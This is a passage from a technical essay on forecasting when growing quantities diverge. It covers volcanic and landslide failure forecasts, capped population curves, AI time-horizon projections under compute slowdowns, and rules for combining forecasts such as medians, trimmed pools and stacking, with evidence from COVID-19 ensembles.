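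A forecast of when a quantity will cross a threshold needs deadlines, because nobody can observe that it will never cross. If the forecast gives the probabilities of crossing by years 5, 10 and 20, each can be scored when its year arrives, even if the quantity never crosses.

### Forecasting the divergence date of volcanoes and landslides

Researchers who study volcanoes and landslides have used divergence dates as forecasts for decades. In the failure forecast method, they track a warning signal, such as the number of small earthquakes a day or the speed of a moving slope, and estimate when it would become infinite. They take that date as the likely date of the eruption or collapse, although they do not expect the signal to reach infinity.

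Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, trace the method to a relation that Voight proposed in 1988. If r is the rate of the signal, the relation is

dr/dt = K·r^α

with K constant and α between 1 and 2 in observed cases. This is the growth law from earlier, with α in place of 1 + B. In the common case where α is 2, the inverse rate 1/r falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the divergence date. If a slope moves at 10, 12.5, 16.7 and 25 millimetres a day on days 0, 20, 40 and 60, the inverse rates are 0.1, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, and the line reaches zero on day 100.

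The method can also use a finite threshold. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, extend the inverse-rate curve to a preset intercept. In the slope example, an intercept of 0.01 corresponds to a speed of 100 millimetres a day, and the line reaches it on day 90. When α is 1, the rate grows exponentially but never reaches infinity, so a forecaster needs such a threshold to get a date.

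Bell and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated sequences that all failed on day 1,000. During the last third of the period, the forecast date was too early for every sequence. They blame the fitting procedure rather than Voight's relation. Ordinary line-fitting assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, but taking the inverse of each rate distorts the errors. For example, rates of 10 and 30 are equally far from 20, but their inverses, 0.1 and 0.033, are not equally far from 0.05. When they fitted the rates directly, with a suitable error distribution, the average error was close to zero.

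The direct fit also did better on real data, but it was not always accurate. Before the 1989 eruption of Mount Etna, both methods consistently gave dates that were too early, and the inverse-rate method often gave a date that had already passed. Bell and colleagues also set the exponent in advance, using values from analyses of the complete sequences, which a forecaster would not have had at the time.

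Published hindsight forecasts vary widely in accuracy. *Forecasting Multiphase Magma Failure at the Laboratory Scale Using Acoustic Emission Data* (2018) divides each error by the time to the eruption, and the ratio ranges from 0.002 for Redoubt in 1989–90 to 0.36 for Pinatubo in 1991. On a 100-day sequence, those ratios would mean errors of about five hours and 36 days. The study warns that researchers may publish successes more often than failures and concludes that real-time forecasting was not yet useful.

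Some researchers publish ranges or probabilities instead of a single date. In *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method*, Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2015) calculate a probability distribution for the eruption date and update it as data arrive. At Colima in Mexico, when the signal accelerated only once, their forecasts became accurate and reliable after about 80% of the warning sequence. This would leave about 20 hours of warning in a 100-hour sequence. Sequences with several accelerations were harder to forecast.

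*Using volcanic tremor for eruption forecasting at White Island volcano, New Zealand* (2015) tests forecast windows on data from August 2011 to January 2014. Four of the five small eruptions in that period fell inside a window. The chance of an eruption on a given day was 21% inside a window and 0.57% overall. The windows were informative, but most days inside them had no eruption. The researchers had tuned their algorithm on the same period, so it might do worse on new data.

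Landslide forecasters also have to deal with accelerations that stop before the slope fails. Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues (2021), in *Movements, failure and climatic control of the Veslemannen rockslide, Western Norway*, report that repeated accelerations led to 16 red-level alerts with evacuations. The inverse-rate method was of little value until the final phase before the slope collapsed in September 2019.

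*Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems*, a recent preprint by Lei and Sornette (2026), proposes an earlier warning sign based on how long a material's movement slows down before reaching its minimum speed. Across rocks, glass, paper, landslides and glaciers, the total time to failure is on average about 1.53 times as long as this period, but individual cases can be far from the average. At Veslemannen, the minimum came after 9 days. Multiplying by 1.53 gives failure on day 14, but the slope failed on day 22. Lei and Sornette expect forecasters to update and sometimes restart their predictions, "inevitably producing false alarms".

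These results support forecasting divergence dates instead of infinite values, but they also show that a complete forecast includes a range around the date and a probability that the acceleration will stop. Volcanologists can estimate both from repeated eruptions, but a forecaster of world output has only one history to learn from.

### Objections to replacing the mean

Critics can object that a median leaves out the extreme cases, which may matter most. In year 10 of the running example, raising curve S's weight from 1% to 49% and lowering curve E's by the same amount leaves the median at 1,024, so a reader who saw only the median would miss a large change in the forecast.

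The mean does no better here, since it is infinite with either weight. The diverged share does show the change, rising from 1% to 49%. Before the divergence date, the forecaster also needs threshold probabilities. In year 9, no curve has diverged, but there is a 1% chance that the quantity exceeds a million. The objection holds for a median published alone but is much weaker when the full set of results is reported.

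Medians can also jump when a small change in the weights moves the halfway point from one curve to another. With weights of 49% on curve L, 50% on curve E and 1% on curve S, the year-10 median is 1,024. Moving two percentage points from E to L reduces it to 92. Nobody can justify weights precisely enough for such a change to be meaningful.

Part of this jump comes from treating each curve's forecast as a single number. Suppose that the year-10 values of curves E and L instead have lognormal distributions around 1,024 and 92, with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm. The same change in weights then moves the median only from about 320 to about 295. But that median lies between the two curves and represents neither well, so readers still need the results for each curve.

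Spreading out the forecasts in this way does not help when the median jumps to infinity or to "never". Threshold probabilities are steadier because they change by no more than the weights do.

The third objection comes from cost-benefit analysis, which requires adding up costs and benefits, because the sum of the medians can differ from the median of the total. Suppose three sites each have an independent 40% chance of a loss of 100. The median loss at each site is zero, so the medians sum to zero. But the chance of no loss at any site is only about 22%, and the median total loss is 100. The mean loss at each site is 40, and the means sum to 120, which is the mean total loss.

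An analyst can avoid adding medians by calculating the total cost in each simulated case and then summarising the totals. The expected cost is often finite even when the mean of the forecast quantity is not. If the quantity has a 70% chance of exceeding 1,000 by year 10, and exceeding it would cost 50 however large the excess, the expected cost is 35. A precaution that costs 20 and fully prevents the loss is then worth buying on average.

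Discounting also gives a finite mean when one curve never reaches the threshold. Suppose a benefit of 100 arrives when the quantity reaches 1,000, and the analyst discounts it continuously at 5% a year. Its present value is about 72 on curve S, 61 on curve E and zero on curve L, which never reaches 1,000. The weighted mean is about 43, although the mean crossing date is infinite.

These calculations work because the cost and the discounted benefit have upper limits. If the cost rises in proportion to the quantity, the expected cost in year 10 is infinite. The forecaster can still report a median cost, but the analyst's sum needs the expected cost. Making the expected cost finite requires limiting the extreme values or combining the forecasts by a different rule.

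## The case for capping the curve before it diverges

The most direct way to make the mean finite is to cap the diverging curve before it reaches infinity. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, argues that the number of people on Earth can never become infinite, so a hyperbolic formula for population needs a cutoff near its divergence date. Golosovsky (2010), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, treats the divergence as a sign that the formula no longer applies there. Both accept that hyperbolic curves described past population well, but regard them as approximations that work only over a limited range.

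The formula becomes implausible well before it reaches infinity. Its simplest form makes the growth rate proportional to total population. *The HKV method of solving of replicator equations* (2012) objects that this makes no "biological" sense for large populations, since each person's rate of reproduction would depend on the world's population. On Yakovenko's hyperbola, which diverges in 2030, population would double between 2028 and 2029 and again in the next six months, less time than a pregnancy takes.

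In the running example, the same argument rules out curve S's infinite value in year 10, but it gives no finite value to replace it.

### Five operations called truncation

Forecasters use the word "truncation" for at least five different operations, and each makes its own assumptions.

Limiting the value means replacing everything above a cap M with M. The forecaster assumes that the diverged cases end up at M, so the mean is too low if they go higher and too high if growth stalls earlier. A cap on the whole mixture eventually affects the other curves too. With a cap of 10,000, for example, curve E passes the cap in year 13.3, and the year-20 mean is about 7,000. Without the cap, curve E alone would contribute more than 720,000 to that mean. Climate economists sometimes cap losses or utility instead, which leaves the forecast quantity uncapped.

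Limiting the forecast period means publishing nothing after a certain date. The forecaster assumes that nobody needs the later values and that every curve is usable until then. Earlier forecasts are unchanged, but the end date implicitly caps the mean. Curve S supplies a fifth of the final mean if the forecast stops in year 7, but stopping at year 9.9 gives a final mean of about 140 billion. When the divergence date is uncertain, the forecast has to end before the earliest possible divergence, and the superexponential curve in the AI 2027 forecast has no safe end date.

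Some programs silently discard diverged draws. A forecaster may also discard them deliberately, because infinite values are impossible. This assumes that a draw with an impossible ending was wrong from the beginning, yet growth could follow curve S until year 9 and then slow. The year-10 mean of 741 excludes that case, so it is too low if very fast growth is possible. Yakovenko finds that a hyperbolic curve fits world population well from about 1700 to 2000. A forecaster who rejected that curve in 1800 because it ends at infinity would have lost a good description of the next two centuries.

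Building a ceiling into the equation makes the curve slow down as it rises. One way is to multiply the growth law by a term that shrinks to zero at a ceiling K:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)·(1 − y/K)

The forecaster has to assume both the ceiling, K, and how the curve approaches it. Growth slows slightly even far below K. With this change, curve S reaches about 99.8% of K by year 10, whether K is ten thousand or one billion. The year-10 mean is therefore almost the same as if the forecaster had replaced infinity with K.

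A forecaster can follow the diverging curve up to a chosen threshold and then switch to another model, as the AI 2027 forecast does. This assumes that each model is right on its own side of the threshold, and any error in the second model carries over into the result. Suppose the forecaster switches from curve S to a curve that doubles every year when S reaches 1,000. The year-10 value is about 11,300, and the mean of the mixture is about 850. If the switch happens at one million instead, the year-10 value is about 2.3 million and the mean is about 24,100.

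| Operation | Setting | Year-10 mean |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the value | Cap of one million | 10,700 |
| Limit the forecast period | Stop after year 9 | No forecast (38,000 in year 9) |
| Discard diverged draws | Delete curve S in year 10 | 741 |
| Build in a ceiling | K of one million | 10,700 |
| Hand over to another model | At one million, then double every year | 24,100 |

The median is 1,024 in all four cases that have a year-10 forecast. A forecaster who reports a mean and says only that the forecast was "truncated" omits the information readers need most.

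### How the cap decides the mean

Curves E and L contribute about 734 to the year-10 mean, so for any cap M above 1,024

mean ≈ 734 + 0.01·M

With the same curves and weights, a cap of ten thousand gives a mean of about 830, a cap of one million gives about 10,700, and a cap of one billion gives about 10 million. If the forecaster has no good reason to prefer one cap to another, the mean mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of cap.

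The formula multiplies the cap by the weight on curve S, so raising the cap tenfold has the same effect as raising the weight from 1% to 10% while holding the other curves' contribution fixed. An equal proportional error in either one distorts the average equally, although forecasters often debate the weight at length and treat the cap as a technical detail.

Curve S contributes less than a tenth of the mean only if the cap is below about 8,200, or eight times curve E's value. Setting the cap that low amounts to forecasting that even the fastest growth will stay fairly close to the central curve.

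The cap can also largely determine the mean before the central divergence date. In the earlier example, curve S diverges between year 8 and year 12, and its near misses made the year-8 mean infinite. A cap of one million reduces that mean to about 3,600, while a cap of one billion reduces it to about 1.07 million, which is about 300 times as large. The increase is smaller than in year 10 because few of the near misses are large enough to reach the higher cap.

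Supporters of capping can reply that the cap need not be arbitrary. A forecaster might base it on a physical limit, an input that will run out, or the range of the measuring instrument.

### Physical limits

The safest physical limits tend to be too high to help. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so a limit of one person per square metre would cap the population at about 149 trillion. Nobody would dispute that limit, but it is about 18,000 times the current population of 8.3 billion, a UN estimate reported in the newspaper Kurier (*Weltbevölkerung*, 2026). With this cap, a diverging curve given a weight of 1% would add about 1.5 trillion people to the mean forecast.

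A tighter limit would give a more sensible mean, but it needs more assumptions. A limit based on food supply, for instance, requires a forecast of farm yields. The forecaster then has to defend that forecast, and can no longer justify the limit just by pointing out that infinity is impossible.

Yakovenko proposes that the human lifespan limits how fast population can grow. On a simple hyperbola the growth rate is 1/(t_c − t), so the time population needs to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at the current rate always equals the time left before divergence. Yakovenko expects the hyperbolic pattern to break down when this time becomes comparable to a human life. This reasoning gives an approximate date for the slowdown, but a forecaster still needs an equation to turn that date into a maximum population.

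### Bounded replacements for hyperbolic population growth

The best-known replacement comes from the physicist Sergei Kapitza. Golosovsky considers his 1996 version the most insightful of the empirical ones. The hyperbola N = C/(t_c − t) grows at a speed of C/(t_c − t)², which becomes infinite at t_c. Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = C/((t_c − t)² + τ²)

The speed now peaks at C/τ² instead of becoming infinite. Integrating gives

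N = (C/τ)·arccot((t_c − t)/τ)

The capped curve is almost the same as the hyperbola long before t_c and levels off at πC/τ long after it. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* reports that Kapitza set C at 186 billion person-years, t_c at 2007 and τ at 42 years, which he identified with a human lifetime. These values give a ceiling of about 14 billion people.

Kapitza (1992), in *A mathematical model for global population growth*, put the ceiling at 15 billion. In a later text, Kapitza lowered it to between 10 and 12 billion, moved the critical date to 2000 and used a lifespan of 45 years. These changes are small compared with the difference between 14 billion and infinity, but they show that the lifespan argument alone does not determine the ceiling.

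Yakovenko's replacement changes the population instead of its speed of growth. He takes the straight line that 1/N follows on a hyperbola and bends it so that it turns upward before it reaches zero:

1/N = √((t_c − t)² + τ²)/C, so N = C/√((t_c − t)² + τ²)

Population then peaks at C/τ in the year t_c. With C at 263 billion person-years and τ at 32 years, the peak is about 8.23 billion in 2030. The curve is symmetric around its peak, so population falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, the same value the formula gives for 1998. In a fuller version of the equations, population eventually settles near 0.44 billion. The shape of the decline comes from the square root in the formula, and no observations support it because the decline is entirely in the future.

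The two replacements differ at t_c, when population grows fastest on Kapitza's curve and stops growing on Yakovenko's. Yakovenko argues that the data contradict Kapitza's version, because the straight part of the graph of 1/N points to a t_c of 2030 and the speed of growth peaked decades before then. Golosovsky writes that one form of Kapitza's equation "cannot be easily justified" and that the reasons for the slowdown remain obscure. He also lists other curves that avoid the infinity, including delayed logistic curves and sums of exponential or logistic curves.

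The choice between the two curves depends heavily on data from after growth slowed. With Yakovenko's constants, his curve is only 3% below the corresponding hyperbola in 1900, 12% below it in 1970 and 32% below it in 2000. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to measure world population to within a few per cent to see any sign of the slowdown, and could have explained even that gap by choosing a slightly later divergence date.

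In Yakovenko's comparison, hyperbolas that diverge in 2040 or 2050 also fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well. Only the later observations, combined with his square-root formula, rule them out. The formula always gives a smaller population than its corresponding hyperbola, so for the formula to fit the data, the hyperbola must run slightly above them, which requires an early divergence date. The 2030 peak therefore depends on the chosen replacement for the hyperbola as well as on the data.

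Golosovsky's own model shows what can go wrong when a forecaster takes a limit from earlier data. It restricts the growth rate instead of the population. If S is surplus output per person and m is the subsistence level, then

growth rate = r·S/(S + m)

The model caps the growth rate at r, so population cannot reach infinity in finite time. With r at 1.3% a year, the model matches the data while population is below about 2 billion. The cap was too low for the next few decades, when the actual growth rate rose above it and peaked at about 2.1% in 1962.

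Yakovenko's forecast already has a similar problem. The UN's population estimate of 8.3 billion exceeds his maximum of 8.23 billion, four years before his predicted peak. He fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which he notes are slightly lower than the UN's, so the choice of data may explain part of the excess. He also allows that the decline might come a decade or two later than 2030. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

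Even so, the three limits of 8.23, 10.3 and 14 billion differ by a factor of only 1.7. If a forecaster gives 99% of the weight to the UN's 10.3 billion and 1% to a capped hyperbola, the mean is 10.34 billion with Kapitza's cap of 14 billion and 10.28 billion with Yakovenko's cap of 8.23 billion. The choice of cap hardly matters because every candidate is close to the main forecast. But forecasters can narrow the cap this much only because growth has visibly slowed, which also shows that the original hyperbola has failed. In the running example, growth hasn't slowed yet, and the caps range from ten thousand to one billion.

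### Inputs that run out

A forecaster may know more about the inputs to growth than about its final limit. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) apply this idea to AI by asking what would happen to METR's time horizon if the computing power used to develop AI grew more slowly. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while computing power also grew exponentially.

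In their model, the time horizon Y depends on the computing power used for training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·E^λ, with θ, β and λ all positive

A positive β means that each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. When E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If F is a power law, and training and experiments keep constant shares of total computing power, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of that total.

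To check part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with one shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, and about 95% after a correction for inefficient training. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive because they tested only two families.

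The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 and extends the 2029–30 growth rate afterwards. Computing power stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. A one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. For example, if growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive one year late and a milestone due in 2032 would arrive four years late.

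The delays also depend on the returns to extra computing power. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed those returns to diminish, the delay for a one-week time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference. With them included, halving the growth of computing power cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

These results give no number to use as a cap. The time horizon still grows exponentially after 2030, only more slowly, and it has no upper limit. The model does rule out divergence, however, as a short calculation shows. Rearranging the equation for algorithms gives

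d(A^β)/dt = β·θ·E^λ

As long as E stays finite, A^β grows at a finite speed, so neither A nor the time horizon can reach infinity in finite time.

That conclusion follows from Whitfill and colleagues' stated assumption that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress. This excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own software without more computing power. They say the model is accurate only if the assumption is a good approximation, or until such a process begins. But a forecaster may have given curve S its 1% because AI systems might speed up their own development. The model cannot then justify capping the curve, because it excludes the forecaster's reason for including it. To cap the curve because an input is limited, the forecaster needs separate evidence that growth requires that input.

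### The range of the measuring instrument

The upper limit of a measuring instrument can be used as an exact cap, but only for forecasts of that instrument's readings. For example, a set of test tasks cannot measure a time horizon much longer than its longest task. A forecaster predicting the test score in a given year should therefore cap every curve at the highest possible score.

Suppose the instrument that measures the running example's quantity reads only up to 500. In year 10, curves E and S would both give a reading of 500 and curve L would give about 92, so the mean reading would be about 378. This is a correct forecast of the reading but far too low as a forecast of the quantity. Even without curve S it would be too low, because curve E, which has 69% of the weight, reaches 1,024, more than twice the instrument's limit. The forecaster should describe the result as a forecast of readings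 and report the 70% chance that the instrument will reach its limit.

### When a cap is harmless

A cap does no harm if the forecaster reports the probability of exceeding a threshold that lies below the cap. If Y is the threshold and M is the cap, then for Y below M

P(capped value above Y) = P(original value above Y)

Replacing a large value with M leaves it above Y, so the chance of exceeding 1,000 in year 10 is 70% whether the cap is ten thousand, one million or one billion. The largest of the three means, however, is about 12,000 times the smallest.

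The result changes if the threshold is above the cap. The chance of exceeding 20,000 in year 10 is 1%, all of it from curve S, but a cap of 10,000 reduces it to zero.

A ceiling built into the equation works slightly differently, because it slows the curve before the curve reaches the ceiling. With the ceiling K at 10,000, curve S reaches 1,000 about 24 days later than it would without one. With K at one million, the delay is less than a day. Switching to another model after the curve crosses the threshold doesn't change the crossing date. Discarding the diverged draws lowers the probability only from 70% to 69.7%, because curve S has so little weight.

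The threshold should lie below every plausible cap, not just the one the forecaster has chosen. Suppose the forecast is about whether world population will ever exceed 12 billion. Kapitza's curve, capped at 14 billion, eventually passes that level, but Yakovenko's doesn't, so whether the diverging curve's weight counts toward "yes" depends on which of the two replaces it. With a threshold of 8 billion, both curves give the same answer.

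For other quantities, a forecaster can raise the cap tenfold and repeat the calculation. Raising the cap from 10,000 to 100,000 leaves the year-10 median at 1,024 but increases the year-10 mean from about 830 to about 1,730.

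## The case for changing the rule by which forecasts are combined

A forecaster who caps curve S has to decide how high growth can go. The alternative is to leave all three curves unchanged and replace the arithmetic mean with another rule. On this view, curve S is a legitimate candidate, but a sensible rule for combining forecasts would not let a curve with a weight of 1% determine the result.

Statisticians have proposed many such rules. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) reviews several of them and cites the view that most applications still use the linear pool. The table applies the main alternatives to the running example, with each curve giving a single value for each date.

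| Rule | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the linear pool | about 38,000 | infinite |
| Average of logarithms | about 330 | infinite |
| Average of quantiles | about 38,000 | infinite |
| Logarithmic pool | undefined | undefined |
| Weighted median across curves | 512 | 1,024 |
| Mean after trimming 5% from each end | about 393 | about 765 |

### Averaging logarithms

The forecaster can average the logarithms of the three values and convert the result back:

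combined value = e^(w_1·ln y_1 + w_2·ln y_2 + w_3·ln y_3) = y_1^(w_1)·y_2^(w_2)·y_3^(w_3)

In year 9, dropping curve S and rescaling the other weights would lower the weighted geometric mean only from about 330 to about 300, but it would lower the arithmetic mean from 38,000 to 380.

Curve S has little influence on the geometric mean until year 10. At year 9.9, the arithmetic mean is about 140 billion and the geometric mean is about 600. One second before year 10, the geometric mean is still only about 1,700. At year 10 it is infinite, because infinity raised to any positive power, even 0.01, is infinite.

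Averaging logarithms solves the problem of near misses. Their probability of exceeding a level Y is proportional to Y^(−B), so the probability that ln y exceeds a level z is proportional to e^(−B·z), which falls fast enough for the mean of ln y to be finite. In the earlier example, where curve S diverges between year 8 and year 12, the arithmetic mean is already infinite in year 8, while the geometric mean is about 190. But immediately after year 8, a small share of the cases has diverged, so the geometric mean becomes infinite too.

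A forecaster could instead average on a bounded scale, such as y/(c + y), on which infinity equals 1. Converting the average back gives a finite value in year 10, but that value depends on c. It is about 620 if c is 1,000 and about 10,850 if c is one million. A cap of one million gave nearly the same mean, 10,700, so c works much like a cap and needs the same justification.

### Averaging quantiles

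Quantile averaging combines the candidates level by level. If Q_i(q) is candidate i's quantile at level q, the combined quantile is

Q(q) = w_1·Q_1(q) + w_2·Q_2(q) + w_3·Q_3(q)

Quantile averaging makes the combined median the weighted average of the candidates' medians. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with the linear pool using two normal forecasts, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The linear pool has two peaks, while the quantile average is a single normal distribution centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5.

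The linear pool and the quantile average always have the same mean. The mean of a distribution is the average of its quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1, so averaging the quantiles across candidates first doesn't change it. If the mean of the linear pool is infinite, so is the mean of the quantile average.

Quantile averaging also produces infinite values at quantiles that the linear pool leaves finite. Suppose again that curve S's divergence date is equally likely to fall anywhere between year 8 and year 12. By year 9 a quarter of its cases have diverged, so all its quantiles above the 75% level are infinite. The quantile average is then infinite above that level too, because an infinite value given a 1% weight is still infinite. In the linear pool the diverged share is only 0.25%, and the 99% quantile is finite. Quantile averaging distorts the median too, giving about 38,000 in year 9,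 against 512 for the linear pool.

### Multiplying densities

The logarithmic pool multiplies the candidates' probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one:

f(y) ∝ f_1(y)^(w_1)·f_2(y)^(w_2)·f_3(y)^(w_3)

If any candidate gives an outcome zero probability, the product is zero there, because zero raised to a positive power is zero. When the three curves each predict a different single value, the product is zero everywhere and the pool is undefined.

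Adding some uncertainty to each forecast makes the pool usable, but one curve can still veto the values that the others make most likely. Suppose that curves E and L have lognormal forecasts for year 10, centred on 1,024 and 92 with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, and that curve S diverges between year 8 and year 12. Curves E and L give infinity no probability, so the combined forecast gives it none either. The slowest version of curve S reaches about 132,000 by year 10, so curve S gives no probability to lower values. The combined forecast therefore lies entirely above 132,000, with a median of about 150,000, although curve E gives such values a chance of less than one in a million.

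The forecaster can remove curve S's veto by giving it even a 0.1% chance of ordinary values. A density raised to the power 0.01 is nearly constant, so curve S then has almost no effect, and the combined median falls to about 490. That small chance, which nobody could estimate, has changed the median by a factor of 300. The pool still gives infinity no probability, because including a single curve that cannot diverge rules out divergence, whatever weight that curve has.

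### Medians and trimmed pools

Some rules keep the forecast finite without a veto, but they also limit how much curve S can raise the forecast before it diverges. Suppose a rule never lowers the combined forecast when one candidate's value rises. If the rule gives 1,024 when curve S is infinite, it can't give more than 1,024 when curve S is at a million or a billion and the other curves are unchanged. A critic of the arithmetic mean accepts this limit in exchange for stability.

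The weighted median across models is the simplest such rule. At each quantile level, the forecaster sorts the models' quantiles and takes the smallest one at which the accumulated weight reaches one half. The result stays finite as long as the diverging models have less than half the weight.

This weighted median equals the median of the mixture when each curve gives a single value, but the two can differ when the curves give distributions. Curve E has 69% of the weight, so the weighted median equals curve E's quantile at every level, and neither curve L nor curve S affects the combined forecast. With the lognormal forecasts from the last example, the combined forecast for year 10 has a median of 1,024 and a 10% quantile of about 284. The mixture, which gives curve L its 30% weight, has a median of about 610 and a 10% quantile of about 59.

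Exterior trimming can remove less than taking the median, which is its most extreme form. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) proposes an exterior-trimmed pool. In one version, the forecaster takes each value y, sorts the candidates' probabilities that the outcome is at or below y, drops the lowest and highest, and averages the rest. With three equally weighted curves, dropping one probability at each end leaves only the middle one, which is the median.

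A trimmed mean that accounts for the weights could cut 5% of the total weight from each end. In year 10 this removes all of curve S and some of curves E and L, leaving a mean of about 765. The result depends mostly on the size of the cut. If the forecaster cuts only 0.5% from each end, half of curve S's weight remains and the mean is infinite.

### Choosing better weights

Stacking keeps the linear pool but chooses the weights by how well the combination would have predicted past data. For each observation y_i, the forecaster fits every candidate to all the other observations and calculates the density p_k(y_i) that candidate k gives to the one left out. With the logarithmic score, the stacking weights maximise

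Σ_i ln(w_1·p_1(y_i) + w_2·p_2(y_i) + w_3·p_3(y_i))

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extend the method to any proper score. They recommend it for cases in which none of the candidates is the true process, where they consider the standard Bayesian weights flawed. That is a realistic description of most growth forecasts.

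Yoo (2018) notes in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that stacking still produces a linear combination of the candidates' distributions, so it does not change the tail. The year-10 mean becomes finite only if stacking drops curve S altogether.

### How the rules have performed

Economic surveys provide some of the evidence for changing the rule. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared averaging probabilities, known as the linear pool, with averaging quantiles on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average, which is always narrower than the linear pool, performed better on these data, both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

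Jose and colleagues used the US and European versions of the survey and found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool. Exterior trimming helps when forecasters disagree so much that the linear pool becomes too wide. Jose and colleagues suggest trimming the middle forecasts instead when forecasters are overconfident and largely agree. This widens the pool and, in the running example, would increase curve S's share.

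The evidence on quantile averaging is mixed. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of five decades of research, reports Busetti's finding that quantile averaging beats both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts have large biases. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts gave uncertain estimates. A test would reject the statistical accuracy of the quantile average at the 5% level in 28 of them, and at the 0.1% level in 15.

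The largest test of medians comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Teams predicted reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, submitting 7 quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared the mean of the teams' values at each quantile with the median, using the data available when each forecast was made.

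The equally weighted median had better average and worst-case scores than the equally weighted mean in most combinations of period and target, often by a wide margin. The two usually scored about the same, but the mean sometimes failed badly when a team submitted an extreme forecast. In February 2021, for example, a spike in Ohio's reported deaths led to forecasts that differed by several orders of magnitude. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, and European data later gave the same general result.

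This record supports the median over the quantile average, but Ray and colleagues did not test the linear pool. However, the median's forecasts of cases tended to be too low, more so than the mean's.

Later work on influenza does include the linear pool. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (2026) compares four combined forecasts of US hospital admissions over two seasons. Lower scores are better, and a 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

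| | Score | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (two versions) | 34.4 | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 39.5 | 78% |

In an earlier preprint of the same study, the median of quantiles ranked first and the linear pools second. With only two seasons of data, the order of the top two is evidently unstable. The mean of quantiles ranked last among the combined forecasts in both versions.

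Methods that learn weights from past performance have had uneven success. The Hub's weighted ensembles did well for deaths, which some teams forecast consistently well. For cases, they did worse than equal weights in the forward-looking test from May 2021 to March 2022. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) is closer to the running example because it combines exponential growth with several curves that level off. It tested 19 methods on three US waves of COVID-19. The best adaptive weights only modestly outperformed an unweighted ensemble and exponential smoothing, a simple method that extends recent values.

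### When the minority model is right

Critics object that a median or trimmed pool discards an unusual forecast even when it is the only correct one. In the running example, if growth follows curve S, the year-9 value is 3.8 million and the weighted median is wrong by a factor of about 7,400.

This happened more than once during the pandemic. Ray and colleagues found that when a new wave of infections began to grow exponentially, two or fewer forecasters consistently predicted the growth accurately. In July 2021, at the start of the Delta wave, a single model, Karlen-pypm, predicted a rapid rise and had by far the best score, but a median across all the teams could not follow that one forecast.

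Defenders of the median can point out that Karlen-pypm then predicted further growth as the Delta wave began to fade, and within a few weeks had the worst score. Another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, caught the start of the Omicron wave but overshot near the peak. Ensembles that weighted models by past performance gave these two more weight just as their forecasts went wrong. Ray and colleagues calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week and found little connection from one week to the next. Limiting any one model to 20% or 30% of the weight greatly improved the weighted forecasts of cases, and the Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022.

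The Hub also could not easily have kept the correct extreme forecasts and removed the others. Many forecasts of exponential growth were wrong, and they closely resembled the few that correctly anticipated Omicron. The comparison between median and mean covered both waves, and the median still had the better average score in most combinations of period and target. This is a strong reply for a forecaster who wants good average accuracy over many dates.

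The case for changing the rule is weaker for someone who mainly needs warning of a new wave. Ray and colleagues note that average scores may not reflect that need. A linear pool keeps the minority forecast in its upper quantiles, whereas a median ensemble removes it from the published distribution. But the pool also keeps false alarms, and the reader has to decide how many to accept.

### From four weeks to one long extrapolation

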